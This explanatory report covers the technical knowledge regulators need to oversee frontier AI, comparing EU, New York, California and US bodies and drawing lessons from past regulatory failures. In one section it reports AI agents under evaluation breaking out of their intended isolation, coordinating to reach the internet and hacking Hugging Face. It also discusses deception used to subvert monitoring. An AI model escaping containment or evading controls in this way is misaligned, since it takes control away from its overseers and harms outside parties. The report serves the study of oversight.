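# What technical knowledge non-specialist regulators need to oversee frontier AI

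## Who oversees frontier AI, and what do they have to decide?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those that power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, and until recently they decided for themselves what safety testing to do and how much of it to publish. Binding rules for these models take effect in the European Union, California and New York between August 2025 and January 2027, and the White House has set up its own task force. The officials who receive the companies' safety reports are often lawyers, financial supervisors or emergency planners who have never built or tested an AI model. How much of the technology do they need to understand themselves, and what can they get from other people?

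New York law defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). California uses the same number, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as a test of whether it can break into a practice computer network. *Safeguards* are measures meant to stop a model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering users' requests and the model's responses, monitoring use, and limiting who gets access. A *safety framework* is a developer's written policy on which capabilities it regards as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The American state laws call this a "frontier AI framework". A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a model,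 giving test results and describing the safeguards.

### The bodies and their staff

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission in Brussels, has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it has been able to ask a company for information, ask for access to a model in order to test it, require the company to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and request that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2025, companies have had to tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and to assess and reduce the large-scale ("systemic") risks it may pose. In the year before its enforcement powers began, the office's staff reviewed this risk work with the companies in "technical compliance dialogues". The Commission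 plans to keep using these dialogues first and to use its formal powers where the dialogues fall short. Some weeks after the powers took effect, the office had not pursued any company for misconduct, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real*.

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office has an AI safety team of 38 and a regulation and compliance team of 34. No American body with comparable duties has announced a similar mix of staff.

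New York put its new office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), inside the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that supervises banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine think the department, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, may seek a similar lead on AI (*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The office's first full-time hire is its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company and teaches the subject at Fordham Law (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

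DIGIT collects the reports, and the state's attorney general, Letitia James, brings the lawsuits. In November 2026 she announced a unit for this work under Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her Economic Justice Division (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Both appointees are lawyers. New York may gain technical people through a state centre that Hochul also announced, which will test frontier systems independently and train AI safety experts (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026).

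In California, incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles wildfires, earthquakes and floods. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has the same requirements as New York's law for frameworks and for the reports that accompany new models, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. According to a summary on JD Supra, developers in California have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent. New York allows 72 hours, so one accident could reach financial supervisors there on day three and emergency planners in Sacramento on day fifteen. The California office also lacks DIGIT's broad power to write rules, so only the New York officials could expand by regulation what later reports must contain.

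The US federal government has no statute of this kind. It has the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026 ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who previously headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists other members including Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, and it builds on a voluntary accord with AI companies. It is not a regulator in the sense of a public body with legal power to demand information, set requirements or impose penalties, although Ferguson's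 commission is.

Its leaders have still told the companies that they will not tolerate late notification of incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force sought technical judgement from outside its membership at its first official meeting, asking the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on three kinds of risk: attacks on computer systems and vital infrastructure, misuse of biology and other technology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, and failures of what the task force calls "model control and accountability". The Force has 120 days from that meeting, until mid-February 2027,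 to finish its work.

The UK AI Security Institute is a research body inside the British government's technology department, not a regulator, though it often appears in lists of them. Its scientists test models, sometimes before release, with the companies' agreement. It has many technical staff but no legal power to compel access, set requirements or fine anyone, which makes it nearly the reverse of DIGIT.

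### Six decisions

The same decisions recur in these regimes, though no single body has the power to make all of them everywhere.

| Decision | Turns mostly on | Where technical knowledge comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules cover this company? | Law | Checking the company's figure for training computation |
| Is its safety framework adequate? | Management practice | Judging whether the danger thresholds sit at sensible levels |
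| Do the test results support a release? | Technical judgement | Throughout |
| Is this incident serious? | Law and technical judgement together | Working out what the model did and whether it could do it again |
| Should the company have to change something? | Law for the power, technical judgement for the remedy | Knowing which change would reduce the risk |
| Is it time to call in outsiders? | Management practice | Noticing what a document leaves out |

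Deciding which developers are covered is the most legal of the six decisions. A New York official checks whether a developer and its affiliates took in more than $500 million the previous year, which makes it a "large" developer with extra duties, and excludes firms that only use or build on someone else's model. An accountant could settle everything here except the computation figure.

New York law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they handle ten matters, from danger thresholds to the security of unreleased models, but it barely requires the framework to be adequate. An official can check that the framework covers all ten matters and that the company did what it wrote, as an auditor of any company's procedures would. The penalties apply to a missing or non-compliant document and to breaches of the company's own framework, so it is hard to see how they would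 reach a framework that covers everything but sets its danger thresholds too high. The substance of a company's policy matters more in Brussels, because the AI Office can require a company to reduce a risk that its own policy tolerates.

AI developers don't need approval from regulators in Brussels, Sacramento or New York before releasing a model. In New York, a large developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments by the day of release, and can do so in a system card. But a court may still have to decide whether the tests support the company's claims. The RAISE Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. If a company wrote that its model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, a state lawyer who wanted to call that unreasonable would have to know what the company's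 tests could show. Federal officials face this question more directly, in voluntary model reviews within the Commerce Department. These have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

The power to demand changes varies most from place to place. The AI Office can go as far as seeking a recall. DIGIT can write reporting rules and fine a large developer that fails to file its registration statement, but the RAISE Act doesn't let it take a model off the market. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a bill from two New York legislators that would go much further. It would let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training and for automated AI research, and let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activities. Limiting computing power would add to the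 technical work of DIGIT's officials, because they would have to choose a limit and defend it.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. In New York, the large developers share the cost of running DIGIT, which gives the office a way to pay for outside help, though New York's current Act does not provide for examiners chosen by the state. Knowing when to ask for help is harder, because an official who cannot tell that a report lacks substance has no reason to consult anyone about it.

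### One incident report in New York

DIGIT has not yet received a compulsory incident report, because the duty to report begins on 1 January 2027, but an event from July 2026 makes a good test case. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own. Most were copies of an unreleased internal research model, and for the test OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk cyber activity. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that developers use to share AI models. Suppose the same thing happened in February 2027.

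The company makes the first judgement. It has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", counted from when its staff determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. Davis Wright Tremaine advise developers to make sure their procedures distinguish such incidents from technical bugs. If staff classify an event as a bug, the company files no report, and DIGIT learns of it only through the press, a whistleblower or a report from a member of the public.

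Section 1422 of the General Business Law, in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), requires an incident report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. Anyone can check such a report for completeness in a few minutes. The section does not require the agents' logs, their instructions or the design of the test environment. DIGIT has the authority to write a rule requiring more information after an incident, and technical knowledge first helps in deciding what to ask for.

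DIGIT must then review the report, and its staff will want to know whether the event meets the definition. Tampering with model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), stealing them, or losing control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Neither Narayan nor Soares mentions any injury in July. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true also counts. The Act's threshold for such a risk is more than fifty people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the causes it covers. Whether a smaller harm from such an attack would qualify is a legal question.

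The remaining ground for a report is deception, which applies if a model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The July agents were being evaluated, but OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability, so a regulator would have to decide whether the exception applies. The regulator would also have to decide whether the agents were being deceptive or just using a communication channel that the test environment had unintentionally left open. A third question is whether the episode increased the risk of catastrophe or revealed how high it already was with the safeguards off. A lawyer can frame these questions, but answering them requires reading the logs and knowing what the agents' instructions were, how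 the isolation was supposed to work and whether earlier models had done the same. It is quite possible that New York's definition would not cover the intrusion, even though Soares reports that OpenAI described it as an unprecedented security incident.

If DIGIT decides that the incident is covered, it must then decide whom to tell. The office may pass the report to other government bodies, taking into account the incident's severity and whether a risk continues, and it must consider sending it to the attorney general. If death or serious injury is imminent, the developer itself must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Whether a risk continues is again partly an engineering question, because the same weakness may exist in models already on sale, and a company may have closed one channel between its agents without knowing how they found it.

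The attorney general can sue a large developer only if it failed to report, made a materially false statement or broke its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. She cannot sue a developer under this Act if it reported promptly and truthfully and followed its framework, however serious the incident. A smaller company with a frontier model must file the same 72-hour report, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. DIGIT also draws on the reports for the anonymised annual account that it must send to the governor and legislative leaders from January 2028, along with any changes to the law it recommends.

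### Where the technical judgement could come from

People have proposed three ways to supply the technical knowledge that oversight needs. One is to train existing officials, on the reasoning that much of the work is legal or managerial, that they already know how to use their powers, and that they need only enough technical knowledge to question a company well, without being able to do its engineers' work. Another is to hire specialists who can read the logs, run tests and notice what a report omits. The third is to have external auditors check the companies' claims and report on them. Kupor and other Trump administration officials lean this way. Curi reports that they believe third-party audits, with direct reporting to corporate boards, carry consequences under securities law that rival traditional government oversight. The RAISE Act 2.0 would have the state license the auditors. Ben Snyder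 of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that such auditors need the same kind of technical background as the companies' own researchers to assess claims "without companies being able to run circles around them".

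## What went wrong when regulators could not judge a complex technical system?

People who want to train officials, hire specialists or rely on auditors all worry that a regulator with too little technical knowledge will miss something important. Oversight of frontier AI is too recent to show how often that happens, but older regulators have a longer record. After some of their worst failures, investigators read internal papers, interviewed staff and worked out what officials had known and when. Four of the cases below come from aviation, finance, cars and nuclear power. The fifth is a New York City law on automated hiring, where the technology is a form of AI.

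### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States. In 2012 Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX, a new version of a 1967 airliner. Its larger engines sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed the nose pointing too high, MCAS could push it down by moving the horizontal stabilizer (the small wing at the tail) without any command from the pilots. The FAA had to judge whether MCAS was safe.

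The agency certified the plane in March 2017. In October 2018, on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, a faulty sensor sent MCAS false readings, and the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after the same kind of sensor failure. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA then convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine how it had approved the flight controls. According to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing had briefed disconnected groups within the agency. Many of the documents Boeing submitted were revisions of papers for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's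 hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The details, including important assumptions, stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds after flight tests showed that the plane behaved unacceptably when close to a stall. It did not update its certification plans to describe the expansion. Investigators for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing's managers approved a stronger version in March 2016 and that, within hours, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. They also found that the FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash (*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020).

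One of the assumptions that nobody at the FAA challenged was that a pilot would take one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move 1.08 degrees, which should not have been hard for a pilot to correct. The four seconds apparently came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. JATR found no studies to support the figure, and a NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Ten seconds gives the stabilizer two and a half times as long to move. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and had no legal duty to do so.

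Some of the people who knew about that test were supposed to be working for the FAA. American law lets the agency delegate inspection and testing to qualified private people, and a manufacturer can set up a unit of its own employees to check its designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. Each Boeing aircraft programme had two FAA technical staff. The same small group had to approve the work the FAA kept and audit the work it delegated. The FAA delegated about 40% of the project's certification plans at the start and more later. It kept the safety documents for MCAS at first, then delegated those too.

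The House investigators identified four delegated employees who knew of the ten-second result and found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In 2013, a delegated employee agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might have required more certification work and pilot training. In 2015, a delegated employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, the failure that occurred in both crashes, but Boeing delivered the plane with that design. JATR found that Boeing's procedures required delegated engineers to try to settle questions internally before taking them to the FAA, and to file a summary of any conversation they had with the agency. When Boeing surveyed its delegated staff in 2016, 39% of those who replied perceived "undue pressure".

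The two inquiries disagree about how much to blame delegation. JATR noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and concluded that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. It blamed the FAA's thin staffing and poor awareness of MCAS. The House report, by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed "excessive" delegation and regulatory capture, meaning that the FAA had come to serve Boeing. More engineers would not have solved one problem it described, in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts at Boeing's request, for example over lightning protection on the 787.

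JATR's members believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. MCAS used the stabilizer to change how the control column felt to the pilot, which nobody had done before. They reasoned that engineers who understood this would probably have demanded a formal "issue paper", and that the analysis for it would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to bring the nose back up. They made this judgement after the crashes, but it deserves more weight than most hindsight because they identified a specific step that the FAA skipped and what it would probably have revealed.

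The FAA appointed a Technical Advisory Board of independent specialists in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate the redesigned MCAS, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The plane was still out of service 18 months after the second crash. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gave the agency a say over which company employees could act on its behalf. JATR had also recommended that the FAA employ enough experienced engineers that it would never have to delegate tasks for lack of them.

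The new AI laws have no approval step that regulators could delegate to developers, but New York's DIGIT will still depend on incident reports that developers write. Boeing's documents show how a company can mention a system in several places without making it clear to regulators. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations, but JATR's chairman, Christopher Hart, pointed out that following every rule does not make a complex system safe if the rules never anticipated what it does. A New York official who checks that a safety framework covers all ten required matters could easily miss a danger that those matters don't cover.

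### The SEC and Bernard Madoff

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to answer a much simpler question about Bernard Madoff: whether he was making the trades he reported. He told investors that he earned steady gains by trading shares and options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price). He made no such trades and was running a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The scheme lasted until he confessed in December 2008.

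The SEC had plenty of warning about Madoff. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, summarised for the Senate his investigation as the SEC's inspector general, for which his office searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people. The SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. One of them, which arrived in different versions in 2000, 2001 and 2005, was eventually titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about 30 warning signs. In 2004 SEC examiners came across internal emails at another firm, whose staff had worked out step by step that Madoff could not be trading the options he claimed, because the exchanges did not handle enough of them and nobody could plausibly have been on the other side of that many private deals.

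The SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations related to Madoff's investment business but never confirmed his trades with an independent party, though it came close several times. In 1992 examiners looked at records from the Depository Trust Company, the central body that holds shares on behalf of brokers, but they got them from Madoff. In the 2004 examination they drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' own regulatory body, for its trading data, but did not send it because they thought reviewing the data would take too long. In a parallel examination, an assistant director asked the institution that Madoff said handled his trades about a particular period, and it replied that his account had shown no activity. The assistant director did not follow up, and the examiners testified that they had never seen the reply.

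In 2006 the SEC's enforcement lawyers asked NASD whether Madoff held any options on a certain date, and heard that he held none. They did not follow that up either, so the agency had twice held evidence that the trades did not exist. Madoff expected to be caught that year, because he had given the SEC his account number at the Depository Trust Company and assumed the agency would call the company on Monday morning, according to the ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*.

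Kotz found no evidence that money, a family connection or pressure from senior officials had influenced the SEC's work, even though a former SEC official had married Madoff's niece. He found that teams were inexperienced, planning was poor, and examiners caught Madoff in contradictions but accepted his explanations. Two SEC offices were examining Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of them.

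For a second review, *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), the SEC's inspector general hired a team from FTI Consulting, which looked more closely at the examiners' expertise. The review reported that the 2004 examiners concentrated on front-running, or trading ahead of customers' orders to profit from them, because that was what they knew about. The complaint that prompted the examination had raised other serious issues, such as whether Madoff carried out his strategy at all. Managers admitted that the SEC's own specialists in investment advisers would have known to check the returns and find out who held the assets, but nobody asked them. The FTI team also concluded that the examiners did not understand how Madoff's supposed trades would have been executed and settled, which may be why the missing records didn't alarm them.

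FTI then repeated parts of the examinations using data from independent sources, and showed that the data would have exposed the fraud. The Madoff inquiry is better evidence than most because the investigators ran the missing check instead of guessing what it would have found. The failure is also harder to excuse, since the check required only a letter, a reply and somebody who understood the reply.

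Several private investors saw the same warning signs about Madoff as the SEC and decided not to invest, even though they had no power to demand documents. Others invested because the SEC had examined him and found no fraud, and he cited the examinations to people who hesitated. The poor examinations therefore did harm and might have been worse than none. An AI developer could use a superficial official review in the same way.

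The SEC accepted all 37 of the review's recommendations. Examiners were to check a sample of transactions with an independent party, assess tips within 30 days and choose their teams by expertise. Half of the examination staff were to hold a relevant professional certificate within three years. By July 2009 the SEC had also arranged for more than 300 examination staff to train as certified fraud examiners.

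### Car electronics and the ignition switch

In 2009 and 2010 many Toyota drivers reported that their cars had accelerated on their own. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, knew that some accelerator pedals had stuck and that floor mats had trapped others. Members of Congress suspected that there was also a fault in the electronics that had replaced the cable between the pedal and the engine. NHTSA had few people who could search software for such faults, so it borrowed engineers from NASA, who spent about ten months on the problem. They found no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous accelerations, but said this did not prove that one was impossible.

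A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the episode in 2012. It thought NHTSA had been right to close the investigation, but was troubled that the agency could not convincingly answer the public's doubts by itself. The committee recommended that NHTSA set up a standing panel of outside experts and learn more about how manufacturers design their electronics for safety. It considered hiring a full set of software specialists unrealistic because the field changes so quickly.

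The arrangement with NASA worked because somebody had already asked a clear question. Over roughly the same years, NHTSA missed a much more basic fault in some small General Motors cars. A weak ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, turning off the engine and disabling the airbags. In 2007, NHTSA staff noticed that airbags were failing to inflate in these cars and proposed an investigation, but the agency declined. It also had a Wisconsin police report that linked a fatal crash to the switch, but the staff who handled the report did not make the connection. GM knew more than NHTSA but was slow to report it, and did not begin recalling the cars until 2014. The company's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

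In 2015, the Transportation Department's inspector general examined NHTSA's part in the airbag failures. He blamed unreliable data from manufacturers, poor supervision, and a lack of training for the staff who decided which complaints deserved attention. NHTSA accepted all 17 of his recommendations. NASA could presumably have explained quickly why airbags don't inflate in a car without power, but nobody at NHTSA had reason to ask.

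### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

Before 2011 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's reactors from inside the economics ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. NISA had to judge whether each plant could withstand earthquakes, tsunamis and a long loss of the electricity that keeps a reactor cool. In July 2012 an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded that NISA and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which operated the Fukushima plant, had known since 2006 that the plant could lose all its power if a tsunami reached the level of the site. A tsunami reached that level on 11 March 2011, and three reactors melted down.

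The regulator had the essential fact but lacked the ability, and perhaps the wish, to make TEPCO act on it. The commission found that officials rotated through NISA as they did through other government posts, so few of them built up deep knowledge of reactors, and the agency depended on the operators for information and arguments. In the early 1990s, when another Japanese nuclear safety body was considering whether its guidelines should cover long power failures, it asked the operators to help write the reasons for leaving them out. The commission called the accident "man-made" and attributed it to collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

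In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a more independent body outside the economics ministry, and restricted the return of the new body's staff to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2014 the authority absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a separate public body that had supplied NISA with technical support. Japan therefore had public nuclear expertise throughout, but until the merger it was in a different organisation from the officials who made the decisions. The effect of the merger is hard to separate from that of the regulator's new independence, since the government made both changes within two years.

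### New York City's law on automated hiring

Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion in New York City. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates that the tool is being used. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023. The department has to judge whether employers comply and whether the bias audits they publish are sound.

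In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the first two years of the department's work. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors found 17 instances of possible non-compliance at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors' findings are not court rulings, but the gap is too large to be a difference of opinion.

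Much of the trouble arose because the department relied on what employers chose to reveal. The comptroller found that it had difficulty identifying breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to his summary, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they are unlikely to complain. The auditors also criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department agreed to most of the 13 recommendations. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers should expect stronger and more structured enforcement, though it is too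 early to know whether that will happen.

Probably little of this failure was technical. An official can see that a company has posted no bias audit, or no notice to candidates, without knowing how the software works. This takes a list of companies to check, time to check them and some persistence with those that don't respond. Judging the quality of a published audit requires technical knowledge, because the official has to know whether the auditor used suitable data and compared the right groups. The department's review of the audits was also weak, so it would need to improve both its checks on companies and its technical knowledge.

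### Four kinds of cause

Most of these failures had several causes, and the table sorts those causes into four kinds. Toyota and the GM switch have separate rows because the same agency handled them very differently.

| Case | Missing knowledge | Knowledge held but not used | No independent source | No power or will to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | FAA staff never saw MCAS whole; few specialists in how pilots react | Managers overruled FAA experts on other Boeing designs | Reliance on Boeing's documents and delegated employees | Deference to Boeing, according to the House investigators |
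| Madoff | Examiners did not understand how trades settle | Expert colleagues, and two replies showing no trades | Sources existed; staff barely used them | Reluctance to press Madoff |
| Toyota | Few software specialists | None evident | NASA provided one | None evident |
| GM switch | Staff did not link the switch to the airbags | Police report on a fatal crash | GM was slow to disclose | Agency declined to investigate |
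| Fukushima | Rotating officials with little nuclear training | Tsunami risk known since 2006 | Dependence on the operators | Ministry that also promoted nuclear power |
| City hiring law | How to assess a bias audit | None evident | Reliance on employers' own disclosures | Little active enforcement |

Missing knowledge appears in every row, but it never fully explains a failure. The "None evident" entries need some caution, because investigators usually find unused knowledge by reading internal emails, as Kotz's staff did on a huge scale. An audit of a city department's procedures is less likely to find it.

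The column on independent sources is perhaps the most useful one for AI. Regulators who had to rely on the company's own account did badly even when their staff were competent. Having independent evidence was not enough either, since the SEC had it and ignored it. Somebody needs to know that a second source exists and what an odd answer from it would mean. For a frontier model, one such source might be the cloud company that supplied the computing power, which could confirm or contradict the developer's figure for training computation. Asking the cloud company takes little technical skill, though knowing what its answer should look like takes a bit more.

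### Would more expertise have helped?

The 737 MAX is the clearest case in which more expertise would have made a difference. JATR identified the analysis that a well-informed FAA engineer would probably have demanded, and the 24 FAA engineers supervising Boeing were too few to look closely at everything it was doing. They also needed better information from Boeing, because even an excellent engineer cannot assess a system from fragments. The EU AI Office's safety team has 38 people, but it must cover every developer of the most advanced models, not just one company.

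The GM switch is also a fairly strong case, though the knowledge required was modest. A trained screener who knew that a car needs power to fire its airbags would have had a good chance of connecting the police report to the pattern of failures. The inspector general's emphasis on training fits this and is the best support in these cases for teaching existing staff more.

To catch Madoff, the SEC needed to assign existing staff who understood investment advisers to the examination and require them to check trades with an outside party. Training would have helped the examiners it did send, but even that inexperienced team would probably have caught him if a simple rule had required independent confirmation of trades and someone had been required to read the reply.

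Expertise looks less decisive at Fukushima. Officials who understood reactors better could have challenged TEPCO's arguments for delay, and the commission thought that ignorance made NISA dependent. But the agency had known for years that a tsunami could cut off the plant's power. As long as it answered to a ministry that wanted the reactors running, better training might only have helped it understand the danger more precisely, without leading it to act. Independence without knowledge is arguably of little use either, because a regulator that cannot follow the argument still has to take the company's word. Japan's reformers evidently accepted that a regulator needs both.

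More in-house expertise would probably not have changed NHTSA's conclusion about Toyota, since the NASA engineers found no electronic fault, but it might have let the agency reach that conclusion sooner and persuade more people of it. In the case of New York City's hiring law, the comptroller's auditors found most of the missed problems by checking the same 32 companies more carefully.

### What inquiries cannot show

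Governments set up inquiries like these after something has gone badly wrong, which limits what we can learn from them. Suppose nine in ten regulators have too few technical staff. Then about nine in ten disasters would happen under these regulators even if staffing made no difference. An investigator who read only the disaster reports would find weak expertise in almost all of them and naturally blame it. Judging how much expertise matters would also require records of regulators who had little of it and avoided disaster, and of expert regulators who failed anyway.

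In his letter introducing the Joint Authorities Technical Review's findings on the Boeing 737 MAX, Christopher Hart noted that the FAA's certification process had helped to produce airliners that averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years. US airlines had lost one passenger in more than a decade. Throughout, the FAA had delegated part of the certification process to manufacturers. The MAX crashes show that delegation can fail terribly, but the safety record is a reason to doubt that it usually does. Boeing's engineers may deserve much of the credit, since they had their own reasons to prevent crashes. AI developers have similar reasons to make their products safe, but they have had much less time to learn how those products fail.

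Investigators also know which of the hundreds of warnings in an agency's files turned out to matter. The SEC staff who read the complaints about Madoff had other complaints to read, and inquiries rarely report how many equally alarming tips were wrong. Without that number, readers cannot tell how much work it would have taken to treat every such tip seriously.

The comptroller's audit of the hiring law avoids some of these problems because he did not wait for a disaster. His staff took 32 companies that the department had already reviewed, most of them supposedly in order, and reviewed them again. An AI regulator could test itself in the same way by having independent specialists review a random selection of the company reports it had accepted and counting how often they disagreed with its decisions. That would measure how much the regulator misses, but not how much harm follows, since a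 hiring tool with no published bias audit may still treat applicants fairly, and a model with a poor safety report may never hurt anyone.

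## What must a regulator know about how a frontier model is built?

The officials who missed the General Motors ignition fault needed to know that airbags don't inflate without power. Officials who oversee frontier AI need similar facts about how developers build models, especially when a model gains its abilities and who can change it afterwards. Unlike a car, which is more or less finished when it leaves the factory, a model can still change after release, so an official who expects a finished product will tend to check it at the wrong time.

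### From pre-training to release

The first stage is *pre-training*. The developer collects a huge amount of text and other data, splits it into *tokens* (short words or pieces of longer ones), and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. Software then adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, to make its next predictions slightly better. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research service, Meta used 16,384 chips to train its Llama 3.1 405B model, and frontier training runs usually last two to four months.

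Pre-training matters mainly for deciding whether the rules cover a company. A developer must reserve its chips in advance, so it knows roughly how large the run will be before it starts. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission therefore asks companies to estimate the computation beforehand and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the legal threshold. Officials learn little from the notice except that a large model is coming, because nobody can test the model yet. Erben and colleagues recommended two further reports, one when training ends and another when the model is final.

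*Post-training* turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers, which is one form of *fine-tuning*, and then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times, an automatic check or another model scores each attempt, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests at this stage. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New reinforcement learning methods then let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training.

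An official deciding whether test results support a release should ask which version of the model the company tested, because results from before the last round of reinforcement learning may come from a noticeably weaker model.

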